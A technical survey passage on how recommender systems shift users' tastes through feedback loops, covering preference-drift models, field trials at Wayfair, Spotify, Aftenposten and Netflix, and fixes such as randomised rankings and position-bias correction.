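In most of the models so far, clicks change the list but not the users' tastes. If people come to like what they see, a list affects clicks by changing tastes as well as through the position of its items. A recommendation that was wrong at first can then become right because the user's taste has changed. Researchers call this gradual change preference drift.

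### A taste that turns

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a person's taste and each item as arrows of length 1. The direction of the taste arrow stands for a mixture of attributes, such as how much comedy or documentary the person likes in a film. The person's affinity for an item is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, so it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at a right angle and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

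Each recommendation changes the taste as follows:

new taste = taste + s × affinity × item, rescaled to length 1

The step size s sets how strongly one recommendation changes a person's taste. The taste turns towards the item if the person likes it, and away from it if they dislike it, because the affinity is then negative.

Suppose comedy lies at 0° and documentary at 90°, and a user's taste is at 60°, which is the arrow (0.50, 0.87). With s = 0.2, a comedy adds 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10 to the first number. After rescaling, the arrow is (0.57, 0.82), at an angle of 55°. Each further comedy divides the tangent of the angle by 1.2, so the angle is 16° after ten comedies and under 3° after twenty. (The paper's formula for a constant step size lacks a factor of 2 in the exponent. These figures follow its proof.)

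A user at 120° has an affinity of −0.50 for comedy, and the same films push this user towards 180°, the opposite of comedy. Repeatedly showing a single item therefore drives everyone to one of two extremes. Users at 89° and 91° start out almost identical and almost indifferent to comedy, but after 30 comedies they are at 14° and 166°. At s = 0.001, the same change would take about 5,500 comedies.

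### The same content for everyone, or different content for each

If a site shows everyone a random mix instead of a single item, each user's tastes move toward the direction that dominates the mix or toward its opposite. With 60% comedies and 40% documentaries, for example, each user still ends up either loving or hating comedy.

Now suppose the site shows each user the nearest item in a catalogue with films at 0°, 60° and 120°.

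| Taste at the start | Long-run taste if everyone sees comedy | Long-run taste if each user sees the nearest film |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20° | 0° | 0° |
| 50° | 0° | 60° |
| 80° | 0° | 60° |
| 110° | 180° | 120° |
| 160° | 180° | 120° |

Personalised content avoids the split into two opposite camps, and everyone ends up with an affinity of 1 for what they see. But five different tastes become three, because users' tastes cluster around the available items. Dean and Morgenstern call this local loss of variety "mode collapse".

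When tastes drift, a site can also reach high affinity by finding out only whether a user likes an item at all, not which item the user likes best. If tastes are fixed, a site that shows only comedies to the user at 60° falls short of perfect affinity by 0.5 each time. If tastes drift at s = 0.2, the shortfalls add up to only about 2.5, however many comedies the site shows, because the user's taste moves towards comedy. To find out whether the user likes an item, the site can try it for a while and switch to a contrasting one if the reactions are bad.

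### Keeping a taste where it was

Dean and Morgenstern therefore aim instead to keep each user's taste close to where it started. Always showing the nearest item doesn't achieve this unless the item matches the taste exactly. Their method draws items at random, with probabilities chosen so that the items' pulls on the user's taste cancel out.

Suppose the user is again at 60° and the catalogue has a half-comic documentary at 45° and a pure documentary at 90°. With s = 0.2, the first film turns the user's taste 2.4° toward 45°, and the second turns it 4.3° toward 90°. These turns roughly cancel if the site shows the first film 63% of the time and the second 37%. If the taste drifts to 70°, the first film's turn grows to 3.8° and the second's shrinks to 3.1°, so the taste tends to move back toward 60°.

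In general, the site multiplies each item's arrow by itself to form a matrix and averages these matrices over the mix. The user's taste converges to the average matrix's main eigenvector, the direction it stretches most. If the catalogue is rich enough, standard optimisation methods can find probabilities that make this direction match the user's original taste. A catalogue with only pure comedies and pure documentaries is not rich enough, because an even mix of the two lets the user's taste wander at random and any other mix pushes it to an extreme.

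The guarantee requires that people become less sensitive to recommendations over time and that the site knows their original taste. In principle a site can infer that taste from users' reactions, but Dean and Morgenstern leave handling noisy reactions to future work. Even with the largest constant the proof allows, the guarantee in this example covers only users whose taste moves by about a ten-millionth per recommendation. The method probably works much more widely, as the paper's simulation of 100 runs suggests.

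### One reader and a news recommender

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, model a reader whose opinion on some issue lies between −1 and 1. Each article takes position +1 or −1, and its headline changes the opinion even if the reader doesn't click:

new opinion = a × original opinion + b × current opinion + c × article's position

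The weights a, b and c add up to 1. The probability of a click is ½ + ½ × opinion × position, so a reader with an opinion of 0.30 clicks 65% of positive articles and 35% of negative ones.

The recommender tracks the click rate of each position. With probability 1 − ε it shows the position with the higher rate, and otherwise it picks one at random. (Rossi and colleagues write this exploration rate as 2ε.) In their simulations, each run came to consist mostly of positive or mostly of negative articles, whose average position is then 1 − ε or −(1 − ε). The opinion settles where the update leaves it unchanged on average:

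long-run opinion = (a × original opinion ± c × (1 − ε)) ÷ (a + c)

With a = c = 0.15, b = 0.7, ε = 0.1 and an original opinion of 0.30, the formulas give:

| Recommender | Long-run opinion | Articles clicked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random, does not adapt (ε = 1) | 0.15 | 50% |
| Adapts, mostly positive articles | 0.60 | 77% |
| Adapts, mostly negative articles | −0.30 | 64% |

A reader who began mildly in favour can end up mildly against, and the site then loses 13 or 14 clicks per 100 articles compared with the better run. Exploration doesn't correct this. If the reader's opinion had stayed at 0.30, the occasional positive articles would have had a higher click rate than the negative ones, and the recommender would have switched. But by then the opinion is −0.30 and the reader clicks only 35% of positive articles, so the negative ones still have the higher click rate. When tastes are fixed,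 a site can escape lock-in by using click rates instead of raw counts, but this recommender already uses click rates and still locks in because the reader's tastes have changed.

Both outcomes are possible if the original opinion is less than (c/a)(1 − ε) from neutral. This limit is 0.9 here, and 0.45 for a reader who holds on to the original opinion more firmly (a = 0.2 and c = 0.1). Simulations with 1,000 runs for each starting opinion match these limits closely.

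More randomness reduces the effect on opinions, but it also reduces clicks. At ε = 0.5 the positive run leads to an opinion of 0.40 and a click rate of 60%. For a reader with no initial leaning, halving 1 − ε halves the shift in opinion and cuts the extra clicks to a quarter. A site that depends on clicks has little incentive to add randomness.

### A learner that assumes fixed tastes

A linear bandit is a learning algorithm that estimates each item's reward from the item's attributes and recommends items with higher estimates more often. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, study a linear bandit designed for users with fixed tastes when the users' tastes actually drift. Each recommendation moves the user's taste slightly towards the item, whether or not the user liked it, by an amount that shrinks over time.

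The algorithm recommends each item with probability proportional to the exponential of g × the item's estimated reward, where g measures how greedy the algorithm is. Replacing random steps with their averages turns the process into a set of differential equations, whose resting points are the possible long-run tastes. At a resting point, the user's taste is the average of the items, weighted by how often the algorithm recommends them.

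For one user and two unrelated items, comedy and documentary, this condition becomes x = 1/(1 + e^(−g(2x − 1))), where x is the share of comedies:

| Greediness g | Possible long-run shares of comedies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 or less | 50% |
| 2.5 | 14% or 86% |
| 3 | 7% or 93% |
| 4 | 2% or 98% |

Below the threshold, the user's original taste has no effect on the long-run outcome. Above it, the original taste influences which of the two outcomes the user reaches. An even split still solves the equation above g = 2, but any slight lean towards one film moves the user away from it, contrary to the paper's theorem that every resting point is stable. A larger catalogue can raise the threshold. When Lankireddy and colleagues added a film halfway between the two, three users with different original tastes still converged at g = 7 and diverged only at g = 8.

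With a single user, the algorithm's estimate matches the user's taste at every resting point, but this is partly because the taste has moved toward the recommendations.

With many users, the algorithm describes each one by a few features, such as age or location, and applies what it learns from one user to others with similar features. Lankireddy and colleagues identify two conditions under which it can learn everyone's taste. One is that there are as many independent features as users, so that each user in effect has a separate estimate. The other is that the features include a constant, the same for all users, which allows the algorithm to predict one common taste. The algorithm can then learn users' tastes by making them uniform. In a simulation of 100 users that met the second condition, all ended up with the same favourite item, compared with about 70 when the features were random.

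When neither condition holds, no single set of estimates may fit every user. Users who rarely visit are also easy to misidentify. In another simulation, users 1 and 3 had nearly identical features. When user 3 made only 2% of the visits, the algorithm recommended much the same items to both, and their tastes became alike. When each made 49% of the visits, the algorithm distinguished between them and their tastes stayed different. In the first case, the error can't be detected from later clicks, because user 3 has come to like what user 1 likes.

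### Language models and their users

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar argument to the beliefs of people who use a language model that learns from them. In the paper's model, users treat the language model's answers as independent evidence, although these partly repeat what users told it. A false belief becomes permanent if the number of users × the language model's trust in each user × each user's trust in the language model exceeds 1, where a trust of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalising a language model only replaces one echo chamber for everybody with a smaller one for each user, since lock-in can occur with any number of people. By their formula, though, lock-in needs far more trust when there are fewer users. With 100 users, a trust of just over 0.1 on both sides is enough, whereas with one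 user at least one side must trust the other more than itself. In their simulations, 100 language-model agents converged on an extreme view on all four topics. The evidence from real conversations with ChatGPT is mixed. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend bent downwards after version updates, but Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

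### How much of this happens to real people

Shared content has different effects in the three models. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, it splits people into opposite camps. Random recommendations bring everyone to the same taste in the bandit model and halve the reader's original opinion in the news model. The results differ because disliked content repels people in the first model and attracts them in the other two. Rossi and colleagues cite experiments in which people's opinions moved closer together after discussion, which favours attraction. Neither assumption covers boredom, which makes people like an item less the more they see of it. Whether a shared list unites or divides people therefore depends on how they react to things they dislike, and each model assumes a particular reaction.

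All four papers also assume the strength of the influence instead of estimating it from data. At s = 0.2, a user's taste changes within an evening or two of watching short videos. At s = 0.001, with one film a day, the change in the 30-comedy example takes 15 years. The social media trials described earlier lasted seven weeks to six months, too short to reveal a slow drift.

Few studies measure how recommendations change users' tastes over the long term. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) notes that researchers have paid little attention to how recommended content changes opinions over time. *MEMOIR* (2026) tracks Amazon review histories and finds that shifts in what people buy and how they rate it are common, but it doesn't separate the effect of recommendations from other causes, such as ageing, moving house or having children.

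According to *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), people tend to follow even random recommendations, but some may deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their own tastes. The paper models these users, whose tastes would drift less than any of the four models predicts.

Surveys of a whole population could miss even strong drift. In the simulations in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (2023), recommendations changed individual opinions considerably while the distribution of opinions stayed the same. In the news example, if one reader moves from 0.30 to −0.30 and another from −0.30 to 0.30, surveys taken before and after would show the same distribution. To measure drift caused by recommendations, a study would have to follow the same people for years, assign their recommender at random and ask about items that the recommender had not chosen,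 because clicks on recommended items depend on both the user's taste and what the recommender showed them.

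## Field trials that replaced a common list with a personal one

Platforms can measure how a personal list changes people's choices by showing a random part of their users a different ranking, and several have let researchers publish the results. *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) analyses a two-year trial at Wayfair, a large American online furniture shop. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of recommending podcasts on Spotify, and *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* covers a trial at *Aftenposten*, Norway's leading newspaper. Aridor and colleagues compared two recommenders at Netflix, both personalised.

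| Trial | Length | People | One group saw | The other group saw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wayfair, 2020–2021 | 2 years | 9 million shoppers | Products ordered by the shopper's browsing history | Products in bestseller order |
| Spotify, 2019 | 2 weeks | 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast there | Ten podcasts predicted from the user's music listening | The ten most popular podcasts for the user's gender, age and country |
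| *Aftenposten*, 2023–2024 | 34 days | 58,000 subscribers | A ranking score with a personal part of 20% | A score based on popularity, recency and click rate |
| Netflix, 2025 | 60 days | 8.6 million subscribers | The recommender with all new improvements | The recommender as it was before the trial |

At least one author of each paper worked for the company or its owner.

### Furniture

Wayfair fills roughly the first 72 places of a personalised page with products that match the shopper's past clicks, followed by other products. On a first visit, Wayfair knows nothing about the shopper, so both groups in the trial saw the bestseller list. The results therefore include people who never saw a personalised page.

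The 50 most popular dining chairs would have filled the top of a bestseller list, but their median place in the personalised lists was 74, on the second page. Less popular products moved up by a median of 241 places.

The main estimates come from 635,267 people who looked at dining chairs. Personalisation did not make them more likely to click, but the share who bought something rose from about 29.5% to 29.8%. Revenue per shopper rose by 2.1% and profit by 1.5%. Shoppers used the filters slightly less and, according to slides on the trial by Korganbekova, scrolled past 83 fewer products.

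The personal lists had a much larger effect on which sellers made the sales. Sellers whose past revenue was below the median earned 20% more on average, about $475 instead of $396. Sellers with small product ranges gained between 30% and 87%, and those with large ranges between 3% and 6%. So the personal lists moved sales between sellers far more than they created new sales, as we would expect if position mainly decides which items people look at.

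Korganbekova and Zuber also report that personalisation cut product returns by 10%. The drop appeared only in purchases of products that Wayfair had personalised to the buyer, of which about 5.6% were returned, against 6.1% of purchases in the control group. The personalised group's other purchases were returned as often as the control group's. The control group has no equivalent set of purchases, because Wayfair personalised nothing for it. Someone who buys a chair like those they have already looked at may be surer of the choice anyway, so some of the 10% could reflect who bought these products rather than an effect of personalisation. The evidence on repeat purchases is better. Between 30 and 500 days after a first purchase, the odds that a buyer had bought again in the same category were 2% to 4% higher in the personalised group.

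In a simulation based on the trial, Korganbekova and Zuber deleted each shopper's browsing history after seven days, as the Safari browser can do. The value of the site to a shopper fell from $25 to $18. With less information about each shopper, the algorithm relied more on popular products, which made the personalised lists more like a common one and reduced small sellers' revenue by 8.6%.

Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, studied another randomised comparison with bestseller lists, at "a large online retailer". *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, by Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), identifies the retailer as Wayfair, so this is not independent evidence from a second shop. Shoppers with personalised lists searched more and bought more. To find out whether shoppers benefited, Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov estimated a model of how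 people search and what the retailer's algorithm rewards. The algorithm gave some weight to profit as well as to shoppers' preferences, but they estimated that consumer surplus (what purchases are worth to shoppers beyond what they pay) still rose substantially. They had to estimate this gain from the model because nobody observes the most a shopper would have paid.

People searched more in this study and scrolled less in the other, and both results are consistent with a better ranking. A promising page gives people a reason to look further, while finding the right product lets them stop sooner, so the amount of searching is a poor guide to whether a ranking serves people well.

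### Podcasts

The Spotify trial changed only the "Podcasts to Try" row of the app's home page. In the control group, each combination of gender, age group and country had its own list. In terms of λ, these groups' lists were already fully separate, so the trial measured the effect of moving from a group list to a personal one.

Over the two weeks, the personal lists raised the number of podcasts streamed per user by 29%, from 0.077 to 0.099. The increase came from new listeners, since 36% more people streamed at least one podcast and those who would have listened anyway streamed slightly less.

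Holtz and colleagues measured individual diversity with Shannon entropy, calculated from the shares s of a listener's streams that go to each category, such as comedy or true crime:

entropy = −(sum over categories of s × ln s)

Someone who listens to only one category has an entropy of 0, and someone who splits their streams evenly between two has an entropy of 0.69. Among people who streamed anything, average entropy was about 0.62 with the popular lists and 0.55 with the personal ones, a fall of 11.5%. As in the earlier example with four users, total listening became less concentrated while individuals' listening became less varied on average. The Gini coefficient over the 1,000 most-streamed podcasts fell from 0.69 to 0.64, and listeners also differed more from each other in the categories they chose.

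The fall in individual diversity is hard to interpret because the comparison leaves out people who streamed nothing, and the personal lists changed which people those were. Holtz and colleagues used age, gender and account age to estimate the effect on people who would have listened under either list, and found a similar fall of 0.07. If we count non-listeners as having zero diversity, average diversity rose by 21%, simply because more people listened.

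Most of the simulated recommenders had the opposite effect, widening individual choice and concentrating total demand. As in Fleder and Hosanagar's comparison with bestseller lists, it matters what the recommendations replace. In the simulations they replaced people's own choices, while at Spotify they replaced popularity lists. A field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar (2019), which Holtz and colleagues contrast with their own, fits this explanation. Introducing a recommender in that experiment left individual diversity unchanged or higher and reduced aggregate diversity.

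The effects shrank quickly after the trial, but this does not necessarily mean that two weeks of recommendations left people's tastes unchanged. Spotify removed the row for a while, then gave everyone the personalised version in late May. Both groups saw the same kind of list from then on, so we can learn little from the later data about what continued use would do.

### News

*Aftenposten*'s editors choose the first four articles on the front page and a few others, and an algorithm orders most of the rest. It scores each article from 0 to 100 on popularity, recency and click rate, weighted 50%, 25% and 25%. In the trial, the personalised group's ranking gave a fifth of the total weight to a personal score, which a recommender estimated from readers' past clicks, and kept the other three scores in the same proportions.

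With these weights, an article that trails another by 5 points on the common score can overtake it only if its personal score is more than 20 points higher. An article that trails by 25 points can't overtake. Personal taste therefore reorders articles of similar news value and leaves the big stories near the top.

With the personal list, the share of displayed articles that readers clicked rose from 52.4% to 60.1%, a relative increase of 14.6%. These figures exclude articles that nobody clicked and articles that editors placed. Most of the increase came from readers scrolling less to find something to read. They saw 11.7% fewer articles and clicked only 1.2% more, an increase from 11.8 to 11.9 articles per person over the trial.

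Readers' clicks also became less concentrated. Articles in the most popular fifth got 84.0% of the average reader's clicks, down from 87.6%. On an average day, readers in the personalised group clicked 229 different articles between them, compared with 128 in the control group, and clicks per clicked article fell by 44%.

That last figure exaggerates the change. Over the whole trial, clicks per article fell by only 4%, because the two groups clicked nearly the same number of different articles, roughly 1,600 and 1,500. The common list showed fewer articles at any one time but had shown most of them by the end.

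Earlier trials on news sites, reviewed in the *Aftenposten* study, also show that the measured gain can depend on where clicks are counted. Google News found in 2007 that a personal ranking got 38% more clicks than a list of popular stories. In a 2010 trial, an improved recommender raised clicks on recommended stories by 30% but did not increase clicks on the page as a whole, so the recommendations had taken clicks from other sections. People visited the site 14% more often, though.

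### Netflix

Both groups in the Netflix trial had personal lists, so the trial measures the value of better personalisation. Viewing hours rose by 0.37% and the number of different titles played rose by 1.2%. Aridor and colleagues measured concentration as the sum of the squared shares of all titles, which is 1 if one title gets everything and 0.1 if ten titles share equally. Concentration fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays.

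The top 5% of titles lost share, mostly to titles between the middle of the popularity ranking and the top 5%. The bottom half hardly gained. To explain this, Aridor and colleagues propose that a recommender falls back on popular titles when it has too little evidence about a user's taste for others. A better algorithm needs less evidence, which helps moderately popular titles, but the least popular ones still have too few viewers to learn from.

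For a comparison with a common list, Zielnicki and colleagues estimated a model of viewing from the choices of two million users among about 7,000 titles, and simulated other recommenders:

| Recommender that replaces the current one | Change in engagement |
| --- | --- |
| Matrix factorisation, Netflix's method ten years earlier | −4% |
| Popularity ranking | −12% |
| Random | −16% |

A popularity ranking would achieve only about a quarter of the current system's gain over random recommendations. It would also make viewing much less diverse than the current system does, while random recommendations would make it only slightly more diverse.

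Zielnicki and colleagues checked the model against a trial in which they randomly made some categories more or less prominent and observed what people watched instead. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the results. However, the model takes people's tastes as they are after years of personalised recommendations. If Netflix had always used a popularity ranking, it might have different hits and viewers with different habits.

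### Chronological feeds

The trials on Facebook, Instagram and X described earlier compared algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, not personal lists with a common one. A chronological feed shows everyone the newest posts first, but the posts come mostly from accounts each user follows, so it is not a common list. It also doesn't learn from clicks. Switching to an algorithmic feed therefore adds both personal ranking and a click loop, and the trials can't separate their effects. The one-way effect on X also suggests that switching back may not undo the effects of an algorithmic feed. One possible reason is that accounts people began to follow under the algorithm stayed in their feeds afterwards, though the two groups' earlier histories may also have differed in other ways.

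### Why a trial does not measure the long-run distribution

A trial measures the effect of giving some people a different list while the rest of the platform stays as it is. This can differ from the long-run effect of giving everyone the new list and letting their clicks feed back into it, especially when both groups' clicks go into the same record.

Suppose item 1 has relevance 0.5 and item 2 has relevance 0.4, but a shared popularity ranking has locked in with item 2 on top. Each user of this list adds, on average, 0.10 more clicks to item 2 than to item 1. The site then starts a trial in which some users get a personal list that correctly puts item 1 first, and each of them adds, on average, 0.26 more clicks to item 1 than to item 2. If the popularity ranking counts everyone's clicks, item 2's lead shrinks when more than about 28% of users have the personal list (0.10/(0.10 + 0.26)).

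With two equal halves, the lead shrinks by 0.08 clicks per user, so a lead of 100 clicks disappears after about 1,250 users. From then on, the common list is also in the right order, both groups click equally often, and the trial shows no benefit from personal lists. Without the trial, the common list would have stayed in the wrong order forever. Because the groups share data, they behave more alike than they would if each policy ran on its own.

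Something similar could have happened at Wayfair. Korganbekova and Zuber say the bestseller list ranked products by aggregate popularity and was updated during the day, which suggests that it counted purchases by both groups. If so, the personalised group's purchases from small sellers moved those sellers' products up the control group's list, and the trial understates how much personal lists spread sales.

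Small trials have the opposite problem, because most of the data comes from the rest of the site. *Aftenposten* has about 700,000 daily users, and only about 29,000 people had personal lists. If the popularity score counts all readers' clicks, almost all the clicks it counted came from people with the common list. Giving everyone a personal list would spread clicks over more articles, which would change the popularity scores and so the lists again. The trial could not measure this feedback.

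Spotify avoided the problem by fixing both sets of recommendations before the trial. But clicks then could not change any list, so there was no feedback loop to observe.

The two groups in a trial can also compete for the same items. In the earlier example of two flats of quality 8 and 4, a public ranking can't improve the average because somebody has to take each flat. If two people choose in random order and only one can see the ranking, that person gets the better flat for certain when choosing first and half of the time when choosing second. Their average is therefore 7, and the other person's is 5. A trial would find a gain of 2, although showing the ranking to both would leave the average at 6. This problem affects shops with limited stock but not streaming services. A trial could also miss a loss from higher prices, because if sellers responded to personal lists by charging more, both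 groups would pay the increase.

Catalogues also change. Most articles at *Aftenposten* get the largest share of their clicks on the first day, and so many titles joined and left Netflix during the trial that Aridor and colleagues couldn't use earlier popularity to sort them into groups. An article that people stop reading after a few days has no useful limiting click share. A property of the whole site, such as the share of clicks going to the top fifth of articles, can still settle in the long run.

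A long trial doesn't guarantee that each user is exposed for long. Wayfair's trial lasted two years, but the median dining-chair shopper visited twice and spent 15 minutes on the site in total. Even with millions of users, a trial produces only one history of a popularity ranking that they all share.

### Designs that would come closer

A better design runs several complete copies of the ranking, like the parallel worlds of Music Lab. Each copy has its own users, click counts and trained recommender, and no clicks pass between copies. Some copies use the common rule and others the personal one. Researchers compare the copies, not the individual users, and look at how much copies with the same rule differ.

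A trial needs several copies of the ranking to reliably show that the final order can vary. In the two-item example, two copies end up with different orders only about 40% of the time, but with ten copies the chance that at least one differs from the rest is 96%. Comparing the two rules also takes several copies of each. With five per rule, even the clearest possible result would occur by chance in one of the 252 possible assignments of copies to rules.

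Rankings in ten equal copies of a trial take about ten times as long to settle, as do separate rankings for ten groups. Recommenders trained on a tenth of the data would also be less accurate, which probably puts personal lists at a greater disadvantage than popularity lists. Large platforms can run copies more easily. For example, ten copies of the Netflix trial would each have had about 856,000 subscribers.

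None of the trials in the table used this design. The live news rankings of D'Ignazi and colleagues came closest, but there the engagement reward changed together with λ. An older experiment, in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, used separate click records and also dealt with the changing catalogue. Nearly a thousand volunteers rated jokes on a site for 45 days, and each of the two groups had its own popularity ranking, built only from its members' votes. The site always offered 1,000 items. When one expired, the experimenters replaced it with another of the same quality and no votes. This kept the catalogue's overall quality the same, so a change in what people voted for could not come from better or worse jokes. However, both groups saw popularity rankings, and there was only one copy of each ranking.

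Separate copies still draw on the same stock of goods. Where items are scarce, as with flats or restaurant tables, it makes more sense to assign whole cities or countries to one rule or the other. Buyers in one market then don't take items from buyers in another, and sellers can adjust their prices to the rule. But there are few markets and they differ, so researchers would need to pair similar ones or compare each market with its own past.

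Another option is to switch the whole site between rules at random. *Personalized Search* (2015) describes such a trial on the document server of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Every ten minutes, the site picked a weight for personal recommendations at random from six values between 0 and 1. All users had the same setting at any one time, so a site can test several degrees of personalisation this way without dividing its users. But clicks made under one setting are still in the record when the next one begins, so ten-minute periods can only show immediate effects. To measure where clicks settle, the site would have to make each period longer than the ranking takes to settle and start each one from the same saved click counts.

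## Weakening the feedback: randomised rankings and corrected clicks

A site can weaken the click feedback loop by showing some items regardless of their past clicks, or by correcting its click counts for the position each item had when users clicked it. Bandit rankers, which select items to test, do both. These methods work on both shared and separate lists, but more slowly on separate ones.

### Giving unseen pages a place

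Pandey and colleagues' *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, the source of the joke-site experiment described earlier, is about new web pages. A search engine that ranks by popularity puts a new page near the bottom, where hardly anyone finds it, so it stays unpopular even if it is good.

In their model, 1,000 users make a total of 1,000 visits a day to 10,000 pages on one topic. Pages vanish at random after 1.5 years on average, and each is replaced by a page of equal quality that nobody has seen. The search engine observes a tenth of the users, and a page's popularity is the share of those users who have visited it, multiplied by its quality. Each user counts only once, so a page that lived long enough would eventually reach a popularity equal to its quality, but most pages vanish first. Visits are proportional to rank to the power −3/2, so the top page gets about 39% of them and the page in place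 5,000 gets one every two and a half years on average.

Individual pages come and go, but the distribution of popularity across all pages settles into a steady state. In that state, most of the best pages are almost unknown if pages are ranked strictly by popularity, whereas nearly everyone knows most of them if some pages are promoted at random.

To promote unseen pages, the search engine shuffles the pages that no observed user has visited. It then fills the list from the top, taking the next shuffled page with probability r at each place and the next most popular page otherwise. Pandey and colleagues recommend r = 10%, with the random insertion starting at place 1 or 2. Starting at place 2 keeps the most popular page first, and unseen pages then get at most about 6% of visits.

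Promotion takes visits away from pages that have already proved good, so Pandey and colleagues judged it by the average quality of the pages people visit. In their simulations, 10% randomisation usually raised this average. The gain disappeared when every page got plenty of visits without promotion.

On the joke site, one group of volunteers saw jokes in strict order of popularity. The other group also saw a popularity ranking, but jokes that nobody in the group had viewed appeared in random order from place 21 down. Over the last 15 days, when all the original jokes had expired, the share of "funny" votes was about 1.6 times as high in the second group. Promoting unviewed jokes helped even though many of the items were quotations that weren't meant to be funny.

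The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of promotion. Ties were frequent on such a small site, and the experimenters broke them in favour of older jokes, which made it harder for new ones to rise in the strict list. Each ranking was also run only once, so part of the gap could be due to chance.

Promotion works less well with separate lists because each group makes fewer visits that can test new pages. In the model, about 18 new pages appear each day. With r = 10% from the top place, the observed users make about 10 visits a day to promoted pages, so roughly half of all new pages are ever tested. If the site split its users into ten groups that shared nothing, each group would make about one such visit a day and test about one new page in 18. (This calculation is not in the paper.) Groups could keep their own lists and still share the results of these tests, which amounts to choosing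 a λ below 1.

### How much randomness ends lock-in

A popularity ranking can still lock in when the site randomises the list for some users. In the earlier two-item example, with relevances of 0.5 and 0.4, the worse item stays on top in 27% of runs. Suppose the site shows a share ε of its users the two items in random order. If the worse item is ahead, its lead changes on average by 0.10 − 0.18ε clicks per user, so the lead can last for ever unless ε exceeds 56%. At 56%, 28% of users see the worse item first, which loses about as many clicks as lock-in does on average.

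The site does much better if it ranks the items only by the clicks of users who saw a random order. Position then favours neither item, and the better one's lead grows by 0.08 clicks per shuffled user. At ε = 10%, it takes about 740 users for this lead to exceed chance variation. Once the order is right, shuffling loses the site 2 clicks per 1,000 users, compared with an average of 11 lost to lock-in. Ten groups with fully separate lists would need about 7,400 users in total for the lead to exceed chance variation in every group.

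When two groups have opposite tastes, shuffling a shared list evens out their clicks without changing the total. In the earlier example, a fixed order gives one group 0.72 clicks per user and the other 0.56, and which group gets fewer depends on chance. If the site shuffles the list for everyone, both get 0.64. Separate lists would give both groups 0.72.

Ravazzi and colleagues add exploration to their model of channels, where a monopoly can last for ever if quality has no weight. They replace a channel's popularity with (1 − ε) × popularity + ε × a fixed share that is positive for every channel. No monopoly is then permanent, even if the quality weight is zero. The chance that a monopoly ends at any step is at least proportional to the quality weight plus ε, so its average duration shrinks roughly as 1/(quality weight + ε).

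In the earlier case with 20 users, three channels of quality 0.5 and a quality weight of 0.001, a strict monopoly lasted 34 steps on average. With a popularity weight of 0.5 and equal fixed shares, an ε of 1% cuts this to about 7 steps. By the same rough estimate as before, the dominant channel then changes about once every 230 steps instead of once every 1,000.

Ravazzi and colleagues also simulate a rule that takes exposure from channels above the average share and gives it to the others. This is the same formula with equal fixed shares and ε = 15%. One of five channels took over without the rule, but all five stayed close to 20% for all 1,500 steps when it was applied. Exploration prevents monopolies in this model, but only the quality term favours better channels. That term had no weight in this simulation, so the rule kept the channels equal regardless of quality.

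### Exploration in a personal feed

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) analyses how a single user's interests drift to extremes when a recommender keeps responding to them. The best remedies were continuous random exploration and a pool of candidate items that grows at least linearly over time. A perfectly accurate recommender often drove interests to extremes quickly, so better predictions do not remove the need for exploration.

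A large field experiment suggests that promoting even one video to a user can change their personalised feed for weeks. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a week in 2022 when a Chinese short-video platform encouraged users to sleep by showing them clips of celebrities saying it was late. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the scores of these clips for a random 10% of users, stopping once a user had received one. About 18% of these users received a clip, compared with 2% of the others.

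In a sample of 200,000 people, late-night use rose by 14.75% in the treated group and total use by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. These people's reactions to the clips supplied the missing data, and the recommender then showed them more celebrity content.

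The rise is credible because the platform assigned users at random, but the explanation is less certain. If only the extra 16% of users who saw a reminder changed their behaviour, each must have added about nine tenths of the average user's late-night viewing. That is a lot for one clip of under half a minute, even among people awake at that hour. The experiment also shows that exploration isn't always good for users, since the campaign was supposed to reduce late-night use.

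### Dividing clicks by attention

Position-bias correction leaves the displayed list unchanged and weights each click by 1 divided by the probability that users look at the position where it happened. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) uses these weights to train ranking models on clicks, including for searches that nobody repeats.

In the two-item example, 60% of users look at the second place, so a click there counts as 1/0.6 = 1.67 clicks. The better item gets 0.30 clicks per user in second place, which the correction raises to 0.50, while the worse item gets 0.40 in first place. The better item therefore catches up even when it starts behind, and the site always ends up with the right order. The order settles more slowly than with a raw count, because the better item's lead grows by only 0.10 per user and clicks in second place add more noise. The lead takes about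 80 users to exceed random variation.

The method depends on knowing what share of users look at the second place. The table shows what happens if the true share is 60% and the site assumes a different figure.

| Assumed share | Corrected clicks per user, better item on top (better, worse) | The same, worse item on top | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.40 | The right order always wins |
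| 90% | 0.50, 0.27 | 0.33, 0.40 | Either order can last |
| 45% | 0.50, 0.53 | 0.67, 0.40 | The order never settles |

If the site assumes that 90% of users look at the second place, it corrects too little. The ranking then behaves on average as if it used raw counts and 67% of users looked at the second place, so the worse item can still lock in at the top. If the site assumes 45%, it corrects too much, and whichever item is second gains on the first. Any assumption between 48% and 75% gives the right order, which fits the finding in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* that the method tolerates some error in these probabilities. This range narrows as the items get closer in relevance.

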